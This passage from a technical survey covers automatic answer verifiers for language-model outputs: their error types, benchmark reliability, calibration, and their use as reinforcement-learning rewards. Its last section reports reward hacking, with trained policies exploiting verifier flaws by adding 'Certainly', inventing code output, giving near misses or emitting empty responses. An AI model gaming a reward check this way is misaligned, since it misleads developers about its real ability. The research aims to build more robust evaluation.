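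The roughly 585 remaining disagreements with the benchmarks' labels all come from the model, which is 89.6% accurate on the cases it receives. More rules of the same kind would leave the hardest formulas to the model, which has no calculator. Replacing the model with a tool-using verifier is an obvious next experiment.

On the three benchmarks they share, AutoVerifier leads CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B by 0.15, 0.53 and 0.22 points, which is too little to decide between them.

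*AutoPyVerifier* (2026) also builds sets of Python checks automatically, by searching for combinations that work well together. One of its starting checks for competition mathematics tests whether the final number agrees with a result stated near the end of the response. This can catch an error in writing out the answer, but a response that gives the same wrong number in both places passes.

### Mistakes between the answer and the tool

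A program calculates with whatever numbers the verifier gives it, even if they are wrong. When Feng and colleagues' verifier dropped the minus sign from −7.00 kJ/mol, the gap to the reference, equivalent to 8.78 kJ/mol, shrank from 15.8 to 1.8 kJ/mol. Simple software could catch this mistake by checking that every number sent to the converter appears, with the same sign, in the response or the reference.

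The verifier can also mix up the two answers. In another of Feng and colleagues' cases, it compares RNA sequences, but its program stores the response as "correct" and the reference as "candidate". The swap doesn't affect a test for equality, but it would matter with Math-Verify, which treats an interval and an inequality differently depending on which one is the reference.

The RNA case has a more basic problem. The question asks for a sequence that folds into a given structure, and many sequences can. The program correctly finds that the two strings differ, but that doesn't show that the response is wrong. A suitable program would check whether the right bases pair up.

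Units can cause similar trouble. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026), which checks individual steps of scientific solutions, compares units with the Python library Pint, and CoSineVerifier's demonstration program also requires Pint. Pint treats joules and kg·m²/s² as interchangeable, which is right for energy, but a torque in newton metres has the same dimensions. A verifier that relies on Pint therefore has to work out from the question whether the quantity is a torque or an energy.

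A program can recognise a unit without checking that it is the right one. In *Physics-R1*, a response earns a small extra reward if it contains at least one unit and SymPy can interpret every unit in it, so 4.9 N would earn the bonus even if the answer should be 4.9 J. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for checking summaries against their sources. Its program first expands abbreviations, such as M for moles per litre, and fills in units implied by the context. It then checks that the dimensions match, and only then compares the numbers.

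### Testing a formula at one point

Formulas with variables are harder to compare because a program has to choose values for them. The CoSineVerifier model card includes an example on the path of a projectile. The reference is

$$y = x\tan\alpha - \frac{g x^2}{2v_0^2\cos^2\alpha}$$

and the response gives an equivalent formula that uses tan²α. The verifier sets *x* = 1, α = 1, *g* = 9.8 and *v*₀ = 10, gets 1.38956 from both formulas, and accepts the response. It also explains the algebra correctly.

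The numerical test alone would have been weak because it used *x* = 1. Every power of 1 is 1, so a wrong response with *x* in place of *x*² would also give 1.38956. At *x* = 2, the correct formula gives 2.443 and the wrong one 2.779. CoSineVerifier's prompt calls for tests at several points when the algebra is uncertain, but this example tests only one. Testing several random values other than 0 and 1 would catch nearly all such mistakes.

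Rounding inside the computer can also make a program reject a right answer. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 does not exactly equal 0.3, so a test for exact equality fails. Programs should compare decimals with a tolerance or use exact fractions. *AMTFV* (2026), a system in which a model checks and corrects its own work, lets an agent choose among exact fractions, high-precision decimals, SymPy and a logic solver, depending on the problem.

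Established checking code also has faults of this kind. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mathematics checker based on Math-Verify that accepted wrong answers because it turned them into the wrong type of SymPy object. The developers fixed this by sending symbolic answers to the LaTeX parser and numerical ones to the plain-expression parser. They also removed questions whose reference answers SymPy couldn't read, because the checker would have fallen back on comparing strings.

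### Loops, failed calls and bad results

A developer who gives a verifier tools needs to plan for calls that fail and for cases where the calls run out. *AgentV-RL* limits its verifier to three Python calls per response, and about 10% of the calls end in an error. The error rate is nearly the same for right verdicts (9.6%) and wrong ones (10.6%), so crashes don't explain most of the mistakes. The verifier made slightly more calls before right verdicts (1.60 on average) than before wrong ones (1.34). If it uses all its calls without reaching a verdict, a developer can send the case to another verifier or record that it has no verdict. Marking the response wrong would penalise responses that are merely hard to check.

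A program can also finish normally and return a wrong result. *When Tools Lie* (2026) studies mathematical agents that receive corrupted tool output. In one set-up, the agent can ask a separate copy of the model to review a result. The reviewer sees only the original problem and the claimed result, so the agent's reasoning can't influence it. An answer verifier could request the same kind of review when a tool's result contradicts a plain reading of the two answers.

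### Cost and inspection

The two systems spend their money at different stages.

| | CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | AutoVerifier |
|---|---|---|
| Building it | fine-tuning on 32 A800 GPUs, then 60 steps of reinforcement learning | about $5,100 at GPT-5.5 prices, with no model training |
| Each verdict | a 4B model writes about 95 tokens | code decides a third of cases, a commercial model the rest |
| A formula of a new kind | the model can write a program for it | the code usually leaves it to the model |
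| What a person can inspect | the program and its result, if there was a call | the exact rule, if code decided |
| Correcting a mistake | add examples and retrain | edit the rule and replay the 5,000 examples |

AutoVerifier takes a long time to repay its $5,100 construction cost. At the GPT-4o prices from xVerify's tests, a million verdicts cost about $2,140, and avoiding 32% of the calls saves $690. At that rate, repayment would take about 7.4 million verdicts, or 900 training steps with 8,192 responses each. It would take longer with a cheaper model. For most developers, accuracy is the better reason to build such a system.

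Code is also easier to correct. If an exam board decides that a torque without a unit is wrong, a developer can find the rule that accepts it, edit it and see which of the 5,000 verdicts change. CoSineVerifier's programs are readable too, and a reviewer could find a missing minus sign in a log of them. But in the roughly 90% of cases without a tool call, the reviewer has only the model's short explanation, which may not be its real reason for the verdict.

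Fixed rules have the drawback of applying the same convention everywhere. In a course that requires units, the torque rule would keep accepting numbers without units until somebody noticed, and those responses would never reach the model.

### Other ways to divide the work

A common arrangement in 2026 is simpler than either system. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) grades 39 models on quantum field theory by first checking the final answer against the reference with SymPy. If SymPy can't show that they match, Opus 5 is given the full reference solution and compares them. Huang and colleagues tested the same kind of cascade with Math-Verify and a much weaker model.

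Another option is to make the model being tested write its answer as code. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), each problem specifies a Python function, and the model must put its final formula inside it. The grader runs this function and the reference function on test cases that span the physically meaningful inputs. The verifier doesn't have to extract or copy a formula, and equivalent formulas give the same values.

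This grader failed on 91 of 140,058 attempts, or 0.065%. That figure includes crashes and faulty reference code but leaves out other wrong verdicts. The grader also marks a model wrong if it derives the right formula but makes a mistake when coding it. The method suits problems whose answers are functions of a few variables, and it would be excessive for a question whose answer is a single number, such as 12.

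Some tool-using judges work without a reference answer, which makes the program's task much harder. The verifier in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes code to calculate the answer itself, using the response as a hint. It is prompted to check the logic against the original problem, because otherwise it might translate a faulty solution into code. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a judge to alternate between reasoning and Python when it scores or compares responses.

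A reliable checker doesn't help if the model gives it the wrong task. *Grading the Graders* (2026) reports on an agent that breaks a mathematics problem into parts, solves them and checks each with SymPy. The checker passed all 42 of its tests. But over three runs on 20 problems, the agent solved 16, 15 and 13, while the same kind of model on its own solved all 20 each time. The agent's results depended mostly on how the model split up the problem, and SymPy couldn't correct a bad split.

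The same experiment shows where code can still help a strong model. If an answer to *x*² = 49 gives only 7, checking the whole set of solutions can reveal that −7 is missing, while substituting 7 into the equation only confirms that 7 is a solution.

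## Measuring how far the verdicts can be trusted

CompassVerifier-32B scores 96.3% on VerifyBench in one paper and 92.55% in another. xVerify-8B is more than 95% accurate in its developers' tests but gets only 64.3% on the mathematics questions in VerifierBench. These figures can all be correct, because a verifier's measured accuracy depends on the responses in the test, the prompt and the annotators' labels.

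### What the main benchmarks contain

| | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | VerifierBench | SCI-VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,817 | 2,500 |
| Right answers | 50% | 29% | 39% | about half |
| Score for rejecting everything | 50% | 70.9% | 61.2% | about 50% |
| How the developers chose them | equal numbers of four answer types | five models split three to two | models disagreed in two rounds of voting | five models disagreed; 30% are rewritten answers |
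| Who labelled them | two people, a third if they disagreed | the same | expert annotators | at least two experts |
| What they left out | proofs, open-ended questions | the same | the same, plus unclear numerical tolerances | items on which the experts disagreed |

VerifyBench is the closest of the four to ordinary responses. Yan and colleagues had 22 models answer questions from 41 sources. They kept equal numbers of numerical answers, expressions, multiple-choice answers and text strings, a mix that few real datasets share. Math-Verify scores 85.6% on numerical answers and 55.0% on multiple choice, so its overall score of 67% would change a lot with a different mix.

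VerifyBench-Hard puts five models at a disadvantage because it was built from cases where their verdicts split three to two. At most three of the five can be right in such a split, so they could average no more than 60% on those verdicts. They average 60.6% in the published results. Qwen3-32B, one of the five, scores 71.8% on the Hard set, slightly below the much smaller Qwen3-4B at 72.4%, but it leads the smaller model by 3.8 points on the ordinary VerifyBench.

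VerifierBench's main results count the 199 invalid responses as incorrect. When Liu and colleagues tested whether verifiers could also identify these responses as invalid, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.7%, while CompassVerifier-32B's fell only from 90.8% to 89.4%. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a developer who wants to detect broken responses.

For SCI-VerifyBench, Zheng and colleagues kept only items on which all the human experts agreed, and favored those where the experts disagreed with the models. Unanimous labels are more reliable, but favoring disagreements with the models also tends to select items where the experts were wrong and the models were right.

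Two benchmarks are called VerifyBench, so anyone who quotes a VerifyBench score should say which one it comes from. Li and colleagues' version covers four subjects and has 3,989 responses, 45% of which are correct.

### Why scores don't transfer

The same verifier can score very differently on a benchmark of disputed cases and on a collection of ordinary responses. Suppose a verifier is right on 99% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones. It scores 97.3% if 5% of the responses are hard, and 65% if all of them are. Chen and colleagues tested xVerify on a broad collection of responses, while Liu and colleagues removed the cases on which several models agreed.

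xVerify-8B's 64.3% is even weaker than it looks. The accuracy and F1 figures for all the models in Liu and colleagues' comparison imply that between 33% and 45% of the mathematics answers are right. A program that rejected everything would therefore score between 55% and 67%. The same figures imply that xVerify-8B accepted only 29% to 40% of the right answers.

A verifier's overall score also depends on the benchmark's mix of answer types. On VerifyBench-Hard, CompassVerifier-32B scores 95.6% on multiple-choice items, which make up 43% of the benchmark, and 80.6% on numerical ones. For a physics dataset with only numerical answers, 80.6% is a better guide to the verifier's performance than its overall score of 87.9%.

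Scores also vary when different teams test the same verifier on the same benchmark. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy (in percent) reported in five papers, including tests with a changed prompt.

| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | VerifierBench | SCI-VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | 92.0–92.5 | 83.1–83.3 | 78.0–80.8 | 75.2–80.2 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6–96.3 | 84.7–89.7 | 89.9–90.8 | 78.0–86.2 |

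The gap of 3.75 points for CompassVerifier-32B on VerifyBench means that about 75 more of its 2,000 verdicts were right in one test than in the other. The prompt is a more likely cause than written reasoning or the choice of questions. On SCI-VerifyBench, Zheng and colleagues raised the same model's score from 78.0% to 81.0% by changing only the prompt. Written reasoning made little difference in Feng and colleagues' test, where the model scored 96.3% without it and 95.9% with it. The choice of questions can't explain the gap because both teams used the same benchmark.

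A developer comparing two verifiers should run both on the same items, each with the prompt that suits it. A score from another team's paper is only a rough guide.

### How large a lead has to be

Even a carefully measured score has a margin of error, because another sample of questions would give a slightly different result. For an accuracy *a* on *n* independent items, the 95% margin is about

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

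Zhao and colleagues used 978 of the 1,000 items in VerifyBench-Hard, and AutoVerifier scored 92.4%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.7 points. Its lead over CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B is smaller than that margin, at 0.53 points, or about five answers.

The 22 missing items make this lead even less certain. CoSineVerifier's 91.9% comes from all 1,000 items, so it was right on about 919. Its score on the other 978 could be anywhere from 91.7% to 94.0%, depending on how many of the 22 it got right. CoSineVerifier might therefore be ahead of AutoVerifier on the items both teams used.

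When two verifiers judge the same items, it is better to compare them item by item. Let *b* be the number of items that only the first verifier gets right, and *c* the number that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy and its margin are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

AutoVerifier's code modules corrected 19 of the model's wrong verdicts on the Hard set (*b* = 19) and made none of its right ones wrong (*c* = 0). The gain is 1.9 points with a margin of 0.9. This is convincing evidence of an improvement, even though the margins around the two separate scores overlap.

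A lead of five answers would be inconclusive even in the best case, where *b* = 5 and *c* = 0. If the two verifiers were equally good, each of those five items would be like a coin toss, and five tosses all land the same way one time in 16, which is more often than the usual cutoff of one in 20.

These formulas assume that the items are independent, which several responses to the same question are not. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of verifier errors on groups of eight responses, in which the errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. With that correlation, 800 responses to 100 questions provide about as much information as

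$$\frac{800}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 170$$

independent responses. Adding more questions is therefore much more useful than adding more responses to each.

### What wrong labels do to a score

If 3% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect verifier scores 97%. A verifier that is wrong on 5% of items, independently of the labels, scores

$$0.95 \times 0.97 + 0.05 \times 0.03 = 92.3\%$$

The second term covers cases where the verifier and the label make the same mistake.

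A verifier that made no real mistakes might score only about 95% on current benchmarks, because AutoVerifier disagrees with 7% of the labels and Zhao and colleagues blamed the verifier for only a third of the disagreements they reviewed. A verifier that scored 98% would probably have learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

Careful annotators also disagree, and Li and colleagues report agreement of 0.88 to 0.92. If two annotators agree on 90% of cases and make independent mistakes, each mislabels about 5%. A third person can correct many of these mistakes, but not those that both annotators make.

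A few wrong labels can badly distort the false-negative rate when right answers are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are right, and annotators mislabel 2% of the right answers and 2% of the wrong ones. They label 98 right answers and 18 wrong ones as right. A perfect verifier rejects those 18, so it seems to reject 18 of 116 right answers, or about 16%. Rechecking every response that annotators labelled right but the verifier rejected would find most of these labelling mistakes, and there are usually few to check.

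### When most of the answers are wrong

A verifier with fixed error rates gives misleading scores for very weak and very strong models. Suppose it accepts 8% of wrong answers and rejects 8% of right ones. If a model is right 10% of the time, the share of its answers that the verifier accepts is

$$0.10 \times 0.92 + 0.90 \times 0.08 = 16.4\%$$

Right answers make up 9.2 of those 16.4 points, so only 56% of the accepted answers are right. The table applies the same error rates to stronger models.

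| Model's true accuracy | Accuracy the verifier reports | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.4% | 56% |
| 30% | 33.2% | 83% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 92% |
| 90% | 83.6% | 99% |

The verifier overstates the weak models' scores and understates the strongest model's. It also multiplies the differences between models by *J*, here 0.84, so a true gain of 10 points appears as 8.4.

A developer who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation:

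$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{\text{observed accuracy} - \text{false-positive rate}}{J}$$

For the weak model, this gives a corrected accuracy of (0.164 − 0.08)/0.84 = 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. If the verifier judged 1,000 of the weak model's responses and the developer estimated each error rate from 100 labelled answers, the 10% has a margin of error of about 6 points. Most of that margin comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, so labelling more wrong answers would reduce the margin fastest.

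The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same for every model. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and model B 62%, and the verifier accepts 3% of wrong answers from either. If it rejects 5% of A's right answers but 12% of B's, because B writes its answers in less familiar forms, the measured accuracy is 58.2% for A and 55.7% for B. B now ranks below A, and a correction that uses the same error rates for both wouldn't change the order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between them, both with intervals. It also warns that a small remaining bias can reverse the order of two nearly equal models.

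For a single model, labelling a sample of the verifier's own verdicts avoids this assumption. The developer checks some of the accepted responses and some of the rejected ones, then calculates

$$p = q\,s_A + (1-q)\,s_R$$

where *q* is the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and $s_A$ and $s_R$ are the shares of accepted and rejected responses that are actually right. For the weak model, checking 100 of each might show 56 right answers among the accepted responses and 1 among the rejected. The estimate is then 0.164 × 0.56 + 0.836 × 0.01 = 10%. Its margin is about 2.6 points, less than half that of the first method, with the same 200 labels.

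The same sample also gives the error rates:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{q(1-s_A)}{1-p} \qquad \text{false-negative rate} = \frac{(1-q)\,s_R}{p}$$

The false-negative rate is uncertain here because the estimate is based on only one correct answer among the 100 rejected responses. A developer who needs a precise value has to label more rejected responses.

### How much a verifier's confidence is worth

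A verifier's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often its verdicts are right. For example, 90% of verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy.

Verifiers are often overconfident, but a small adjustment can help. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) describes a small reference-based verifier from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues whose probabilities became usable after a single correction, temperature scaling. This divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant, 1.75 in their case, so a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.93. The correction makes a threshold such as 0.9 more meaningful, but the verifier still makes the same mistakes, because its verdicts and their ranking by confidence don't change.

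*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) reports a similar improvement for a verifier that checks each claim in an answer and uses the share that pass as its confidence. On 484 answers not used in the adjustment, its calibration error fell from 0.111 to 0.060. Even the verifier's unadjusted score was more reliable than the answering models' stated confidence, with a calibration error of 0.093 compared with 0.139 on the same answers. The models' stated confidence averaged 87%, but they were right 83% of the time.

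A verifier calibrated on one dataset can be overconfident on another where fewer answers are right. Suppose that half the answers in the calibration set are right, and that acceptances with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times out of ten. If the verifier then judges a model that is right only 10% of the time, half of its acceptances at 0.9 will be wrong. The developer should recalibrate the verifier whenever the model being judged or the difficulty of the questions changes much.

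Agreement among several model judges adds less confidence than it would if the judges were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

### Testing a verifier before relying on it

The test below takes a few hundred hand-labelled responses and a set of automatic checks.

1. **Fix the set-up.** Record the verifier's version, its prompt, the output limit and the method of extracting answers. A change to any of these can change the error rates, so the test has to start again.

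2. **Label the responses it will actually judge.** Draw them from the model and questions of interest, with one response per question. Sample accepted and rejected responses separately, and hide the verdicts from the annotators so that they aren't influenced by them. About 310 responses, drawn at random from all the verdicts, are enough to measure an accuracy of 92% to within 3 points. A margin of 1 point takes about 2,800.

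3. **Calculate both error rates for each answer type.** On VerifyBench, GPT-4o is 90.2% accurate on expressions in general but 78.1% on equations. The published percentages imply that there are only 64 equations, which gives a margin of 10 points. If a weak result like this matters for the intended use, label more responses of that type.

4. **Test rewritten answers.** As in Xin's audit, rewrite reference answers in ways that either keep or change their meaning. If the reference is 12.5 m/s, the verifier should accept 25/2 m/s and 45 km/h, and reject 12.5 km/h, 1.25 m/s and 12.5 m/s². If it accepts none of 300 independent wrong answers of one kind, its false-positive rate for that kind is probably below 1%. Report these results separately from those on real responses.

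5. **Repeat the runs.** Judge the same 200 responses five times and count how many get different verdicts. This measures how stable the verifier is, but a verifier can also make the same mistake every time. The 1,000 verdicts still cover only 200 independent cases, so they don't reduce the margin of error from the choice of questions.

6. **Let the verifier abstain.** Send a response to a person or a stronger verifier if the confidence is low, the repeated runs disagree, or the output contains no readable verdict. Choose the confidence threshold on one half of the labelled sample and check it on the other half. Report how often the verifier abstains, because it can always improve its accuracy by leaving more of the hard cases undecided. If nobody can check those cases, report the model's score as a range. For example, if the verifier accepts 40% of the responses and leaves 10% undecided,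 the score is between 40% and 50% before any correction for its errors.

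## Using the verifier as a training reward

When a verifier scores a benchmark, its mistakes affect only the score. In RLVR they also affect the model, because training makes the model produce more of whatever the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. A policy can learn well from a verifier that makes many random mistakes, but a verifier that rarely errs at first can ruin the policy if the policy can exploit a weakness in it.

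### Why random errors scale the signal by J

An error is random if it depends only on whether the response is right, and not on anything else about it. Suppose a share *s* of the responses to a question are right, and call the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates FP and FN. Right responses earn an average reward of 1 − FN and wrong ones earn FP, so the average over the group is

$$s(1 - \text{FN}) + (1 - s)\,\text{FP} = \text{FP} + sJ$$

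GRPO subtracts this average from every reward, which leaves

$$\text{right: } (1 - \text{FN}) - \text{FP} - sJ = J(1 - s) \qquad \text{wrong: } \text{FP} - \text{FP} - sJ = -Js$$

With a perfect verifier the two results would be 1 − *s* and −*s*. Random errors therefore multiply both by *J*.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which also depends on the error rates. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong responses becomes

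$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = \text{FP} + sJ$$

The table applies this formula to the two verifiers in the MATH-500 comparison cited by Gupta and Joshi, where the model-based verifier accepted a third of the wrong answers and the rule-based verifier accepted none.

| Verifier | *J* | Gap when 25% are right | Gap when 75% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Rule-based | 0.90 | 2.15 | 1.91 |
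| Model | 0.50 | 1.01 | 1.11 |

On hard questions, the model's signal is less than half as strong as the rules'. Rad and colleagues estimate that a policy needs about twice as many training steps when *J* is 0.5 as with a perfect verifier. In their theory, the policy improves if *J* is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. They tested this by flipping rewards at random while training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python code, and accuracy rose or fell as predicted.

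The theory implies that random errors only slow training as long as *J* is positive, but the slowdown can grow late in training. When almost every response is right, a perfect verifier gives nearly identical rewards. Their standard deviation is small, so a rare wrong response gets a large negative advantage. False negatives keep the standard deviation higher and weaken this correction. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the share of wrong responses then shrinks like 1/*t* instead of 1/*t*², where *t* is the number of steps, so doubling the training time halves the remaining errors instead of cutting them to a quarter.

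Real training runs also stop before the slower policy catches up. At *J* = 0.3, Rad and colleagues' policies scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports a similar gap between training with and without errors for two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems, and sampling more responses per question didn't close it. In those experiments, however, false negatives did more damage than false positives, so neither kind of error is always worse.

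A developer who knows the error rates can replace each reward *r* with (*r* − FP)/*J*, which averages 1 for right responses and 0 for wrong ones. This correction has to come after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because the division would otherwise cancel the factor of *J*. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates the error rates and corrects the training signal. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics from this method, but nobody has tested it against errors that the policy can exploit.

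### How much random error a policy tolerates

Some policies learn well even when random errors are very frequent. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, described by Gupta and Joshi, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions reduced *J* to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had flipped rewards, which gives a *J* of 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

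In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems, with unit tests as the verifier. They sometimes flipped the rewards for all the responses to a question. At flip rates of up to 20%, the average reward on 90 other problems stayed within a point of the 0.890 from the run without flips. At 20%, the interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so the flips may have done some harm.

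Flipping the rewards of individual responses did more damage than flipping those of whole groups. At a flip rate of 10%, the best reward fell from 0.900 to 0.864 with individual flips and to 0.891 with group flips. One possible reason is that when all the rewards in a group of 16 correct responses flip, they are still identical, so the policy learns nothing from them. If only one flips, that response gets an advantage of about −3.9, and the policy learns to avoid a correct solution.

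Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips each time a question came up, so the policy couldn't learn to trigger them. They also replaced the unit tests with a model that predicted whether the code would pass. The best reward was 0.871 with a 30B model as the verifier, but only 0.704 with a 4B model. These are single runs, and the two verifiers differ in both how often they err and the kinds of errors they make. Even so, the 4B result shows that not every imperfect verifier is "good enough".

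### Errors that a policy can learn to repeat

A verifier's systematic errors depend on some feature of the response, such as its format or how close its answer is to the reference. The policy can produce more responses with that feature, so the verifier's error rate can change during training.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to an otherwise perfect checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B with each faulty version of the checker.

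| Error built into the checker | What the policy learned | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in one format | to avoid the format | slower progress, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | to give near misses | stops improving early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | to begin with the word, then mostly calculate correctly | stops improving at 64.3% |
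| Accepts any response containing "python" | to write code and invent its output | falls to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a perfect checker |

The sum above equals 79.637, but a policy trained with the "python" error wrote a short program, made up the program's output and answered −033.054. The two keywords had such different effects because a model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic, whereas the "python" policy made up an output instead of doing the arithmetic.

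Accepting near misses is the same error as setting the tolerance too wide. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer the policy gave. Nearly all the responses in a group then earned the same reward, which left the policy little to learn from. A wide tolerance may do little harm on a benchmark where few answers fall just outside the correct range, but training can lead the policy to give many such answers.

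A verifier that makes fewer errors can even be a worse training reward. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy could collapse when the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, although it made fewer errors than when it accepted them on both sides. This is probably because a policy that can't calculate exactly does best by aiming for the middle of the accepted range, which is the right answer only if the tolerance is symmetric.

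Several conventions discussed earlier could cause the same problem. A policy can easily learn to skip unit conversions if the verifier ignores units, and to hedge if the verifier accepts "7 or 8" for 7.

Rejecting right answers is usually less dangerous than accepting wrong ones, because the policy can change how it writes them. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected correct answers in English, the policy switched to Chinese. But if a verifier rejects right answers to a whole type of question however they are written, the policy can stop improving on that type.

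A policy doesn't always learn to exploit a persistent false positive. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied programming tests that accept the same wrong programs every time. According to Gupta and Joshi, these errors raised the training reward by 8.4 points, while accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.2. Over 800 steps, the policy didn't produce more of the wrong programs that the tests accept. A word that fools the verifier on every problem is easy to learn, but a wrong program that passes one problem's tests is probably little help with the next problem.

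### What happened with real verifiers

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards from Math-Verify alone and from cascades in which a model rechecked the answers Math-Verify rejected. Each training step used eight responses to each of 1,024 questions. For the rechecking, they used existing models and a verifier they made by fine-tuning a 1.5B reasoning model on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's.

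Fine-tuning improved the verifier's performance on fixed responses. Among answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the verifier identified 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. The table shows the results of using it to supply rewards. Scores are percentages from the best checkpoint of each run. The mathematics scores are averages over six benchmarks, and the science score comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions.

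| Training questions | Before training | Rules alone | Rules, then general-verifier | Rules, then their fine-tuned verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, mathematics | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1, mathematics | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-verified, general science | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

On DeepScaleR, the original model worked better as a verifier without fine-tuning, with a score of 57.3. After about 450 steps of training with the fine-tuned verifier, the reward suddenly rose, while GPT-4o, which judged a sample of responses at each checkpoint, found that fewer were correct. The policy had learned to produce responses with no content, which some model verifiers accept. The table understates the damage because it uses the best checkpoint, from before accuracy collapsed.

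These results are compatible with Plesner and colleagues' because the two involve different kinds of error. A policy can learn to repeat a response that the verifier wrongly accepts, but it can't learn to cause a random flip. General-verifier also writes out its reasoning and was fine-tuned, yet its cascade kept working in all three comparisons, so neither property is enough to make a verifier fail in training.

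In another run, Huang and colleagues used xVerify-3B, which gives direct verdicts, to recheck answers that the rules had rejected. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment, and the policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3% for rules alone. They recommend direct verdicts during training because the verifier then writes no reasoning that a policy could influence. ByteDance reached the opposite conclusion with its own verifiers, preferring the one that reasons. xVerify's resistance to manipulation may come partly from its strictness, since it also accepted few wrong answers in Li and colleagues' tests. One successful run doesn't establish that direct verdicts are better for training.

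*TinyV* (2025) describes another small model that rechecks responses rejected by the rules. In an audit of about 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, though this is a share of the rejections, not the false-negative rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, adding the 1.5B verifier improved the trained policy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step only 6% longer. The verifier's false-positive rate is unknown, which matters because it can only change rejections to acceptances.

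Chen and colleagues' xVerify is much more accurate than Math-Verify on their test sets, but Gupta and Joshi report that using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. Liu and colleagues used CompassVerifier as the reward to train Qwen3-4B-Base. Feng and colleagues used CoSineVerifier as the reward in training on 42,000 problems and tested the result on AIME 2024 and 2025. Each year's AIME has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, which makes small differences between verifiers hard to measure.

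### Why a much better verifier often adds little

A verifier can be much more accurate on a benchmark of disputed cases yet raise *J* only slightly in a training run, where the responses are easier. In mathematics, rechecking Math-Verify's rejections with xVerify-3B raises *J* by about 0.04, so the theory predicts only slightly faster learning.

The policy also adapts to the verifier. The varied answer formats that hurt Math-Verify in Chen and colleagues' tests matter less in training, because the policy learns to put its answer in a box. A verifier that can parse every format then has far fewer mistakes left to correct. The policy can't adapt this way if the rejected form is part of the answer itself, such as a long chemical name.

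Rejections often affect whole questions. If Math-Verify can't parse the reference answer, it may reject all eight responses to that question. The policy then learns nothing from that question, but can still learn the same skill from others. The loss is larger when the rules fail on a whole subject. This may explain why general-verifier gained more over rules in general science (3.6 points) than in mathematics (about 2). However, 3.6 points on GPQA-Diamond is only about seven questions, and Ma and colleagues had built general-verifier from the same collection of science questions.

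Average accuracy also doesn't measure how bad a verifier's worst error is. A verifier can be right on 99% of ordinary responses and still accept one unusual kind of wrong response every time. If such responses are rare, the error hardly affects a benchmark score, but it can dominate training once the policy learns to produce them. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier was the one that failed, even though it had better precision and recall than the model it came from.

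Accuracy is a useful guide when the differences are large. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Yan and colleagues in which verifiers with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. These results can help rule out a weak verifier, but they can't predict which of two good ones will train the better policy.

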